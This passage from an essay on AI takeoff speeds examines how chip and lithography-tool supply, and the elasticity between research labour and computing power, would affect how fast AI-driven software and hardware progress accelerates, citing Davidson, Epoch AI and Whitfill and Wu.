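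Davidson uses 10 billion such AIs to mark the point at which their collective abilities significantly exceed humanity's. In his model, the world typically reaches that point less than two years after training the first one, because software and chips are improving extremely fast by then. If both stopped improving, a hundredfold increase in the number of AIs would have to come from making more chips. That would take 46 years if the number of chips grew at 10 percent a year, 21 years at 22 percent and 12 years at 40 percent.

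Chip supply also affects what AI labour costs. When Davidson wrote, an Nvidia A100 rented for about $1 an hour, and he estimated that matching a human brain would take about ten of them, or $10 an hour. He expected this cost to fall as chips improved, but noted that high demand could push chip prices back up. He didn't estimate by how much, since that depends on how quickly the industry can make more chips.

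Slow growth in tool supply could therefore limit what the first fully capable AI does in its first few years, while barely changing when it arrives. Its owners would run fewer copies and charge more for them. They would probably use the copies first for the most valuable work, such as AI research, and much of the economy would get access later.

Once AI does all the research, software progress can accelerate on a fixed number of chips if r, the number of doublings in efficiency from each doubling of cumulative research, is above 1. If r is below 1, progress depends on growth in computing power:

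growth in effective compute = growth in physical computing power ÷ (1 − r)

The formula gives the steady rate that growth eventually approaches. When r is 0.7, each percentage point of growth in computing power produces 3.3 points of growth in effective compute, because additional chips run more AI researchers, who improve the software so that still more of them can run. Raising growth in chip numbers from 10 to 40 percent a year would then add 100 percentage points to the annual growth of effective compute.

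The wider economy would need more physical capital of every kind, including power plants and robots as well as lithography machines. In Davidson's model, even unlimited cognitive labour raises world output only about fourfold if technology and the stock of buildings and machines stay the same.

### Long takeoffs and takeoffs led by hardware

Growth in chip numbers compounds, so it matters far more in a slow takeoff. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives the length of takeoff in several scenarios, with and without AI speeding up its own development. The last column below shows the cumulative difference between 10 and 40 percent growth in chip output over that time.

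| Scenario | Length of takeoff | Difference between 10% and 40% chip growth |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive assumptions, with AI's help | 0.4 years | 0.05 orders of magnitude |
| Best guess, with AI's help | 5 years | 0.65 |
| Best guess, without AI's help | 14 years | 1.8 |
| Best guess if advanced AI needs far more training, with AI's help | 15.7 years | 2.0 |

In a takeoff of about 15 years, uncertainty about chip output amounts to a roughly hundredfold difference in computing power. That is about two orders of magnitude, half of Davidson's best guess for the whole gap. Across his scenarios, AI's help makes the world cross the gap about 2.5 times as fast, so anything that weakens that help also makes tool supply more important.

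A hardware-led takeoff would depend most on tools. If software stopped improving and the largest training run already used the largest possible share of the world's chips, effective compute could grow only through more chips and better ones. With chip quality improving at 30 percent a year, effective compute would take 23 years to grow by four orders of magnitude if the number of chips grew at 10 percent a year, 18 years at 22 percent and 13 years at 40 percent.

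AI could shorten those times by designing better chips, but a fast-growing supply of today's machines might not help much with designs that need new kinds of machines.

### Would scarce chips slow software research too?

The small effects calculated for a three-year takeoff depend on software improving just as fast when chips are scarce. That may be wrong, because researchers test new ideas by training AI models, which takes computing power. In Davidson's model, software research uses only the labor of people and AI, with no input from equipment. The *Takeoff speeds report* acknowledges that its simulations leave out how the need for experiments can limit progress. Epoch AI expects slower growth in computing power to mean fewer or smaller experiments, which would make new algorithms harder to find.

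The disagreement is about how well labour can replace computing power in research. A large number of AI researchers might choose experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones. Or they might have a great many ideas and nowhere to test them. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for a lack of chips. If it is below 1, research can't go faster than a certain speed, however many researchers there are:

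largest possible speed-up = (1 ÷ s)^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here, σ is the elasticity and s is the share of research input that computing power provides at the start.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson's reply to this objection, quotes Epoch AI's version of it. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of the elasticity between labour and capital in AI research, so it pointed to the figure of 0.7 for American manufacturing and argued that a value that low would be enough to make a software-only takeoff fizzle out. At 0.7, unlimited AI labour could make research five times as fast if computing power provides half of the input, and 2.6 times as fast if it provides two thirds. After that, research could speed up only with more chips.

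Manufacturing is a weak guide to research, though, because a researcher can often replace a large experiment with several small ones, while a factory worker can't do much without a machine. The formula also gives strange results over long periods, because it limits the benefits of computing power too. If it had applied to an AI lab in 2012, with labour providing half of the input, all the computing power added since then could have made the same staff at most five times as productive, which seems too low.

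Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from what AI companies did. Their data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 contains 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace labour with computing power should respond by buying much more computing power per employee.

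The companies did so, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58. On this evidence, a software-driven takeoff could continue with a fixed number of chips, as long as new ideas didn't become too hard to find.

But the amount of computing power may be the wrong measure, because useful experiments may have to grow along with the best models. Whitfill and Wu made a second estimate based on the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. The new estimate of the elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

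The second estimate rests on especially weak data. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for research computing power only for OpenAI in 2024, when the company spent a third as much on it as on training. They applied that ratio to every company and every year, which assumes that the number of large experiments never changed. They warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The first estimate uses the same ratio but depends on it less. However, adding the size of training runs to the calculation changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if the first estimate were right.

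In their second version, if a tool shortage limits chip supply and reduces training runs and research computing power by the same proportion, a company can still run just as many experiments at close to the size of its largest models. Extra chips speed up research only if the company uses them for more experiments instead of bigger models. A shortage would still limit the size of the models.

Other estimates fall between these extremes. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue from past research that the feedback from AI improving AI could overcome diminishing returns. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives a more pessimistic estimate because it attributes about two thirds of research progress to computing power. This cuts the returns to extra labour roughly threefold, making them too low for software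 progress to accelerate without more chips.

The underlying figures can show what this would mean for tools. They put yearly growth at 1.3 for computing power, 0.85 for labour and 1.1 for research output. With computing power weighted at two thirds and labour at one third, research output grew 0.96 percent for every 1 percent of growth in combined input. On that basis, 1 percent more labour alone would add 0.32 percent to research output.

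Suppose AI then does all the research, running on the same growing stock of chips that it uses for experiments. With these returns, every percentage point of growth in physical computing power would eventually produce about 2.4 points of growth in effective compute. If chip quality again improves at 30 percent a year, and developers can't raise the share of chips they use for training, crossing four orders of magnitude would take:

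- 9.6 years with 10 percent growth in chip numbers
- 7.4 years with 22 percent
- 5.5 years with 40 percent

The same range of growth rates changed Davidson's three-year takeoff by only a few months. If experiments matter this much, a tool shortage would slow progress in software as well as hardware, and a software-led takeoff would depend on tools almost as much as a chip-led one. The estimate is rough, because AI could also speed up chip design, and companies could temporarily move computing power from serving customers to research.

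More past data from a few companies probably won't show how much software progress depends on computing power, because chips, staff and model size all grew together. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes more direct tests, including randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers. If researchers with half the computing power made nearly as much progress as the others, a delay in tool deliveries would hardly affect software research. If they made about half as much, the delay could slow software research nearly in proportion to the resulting loss of chips.
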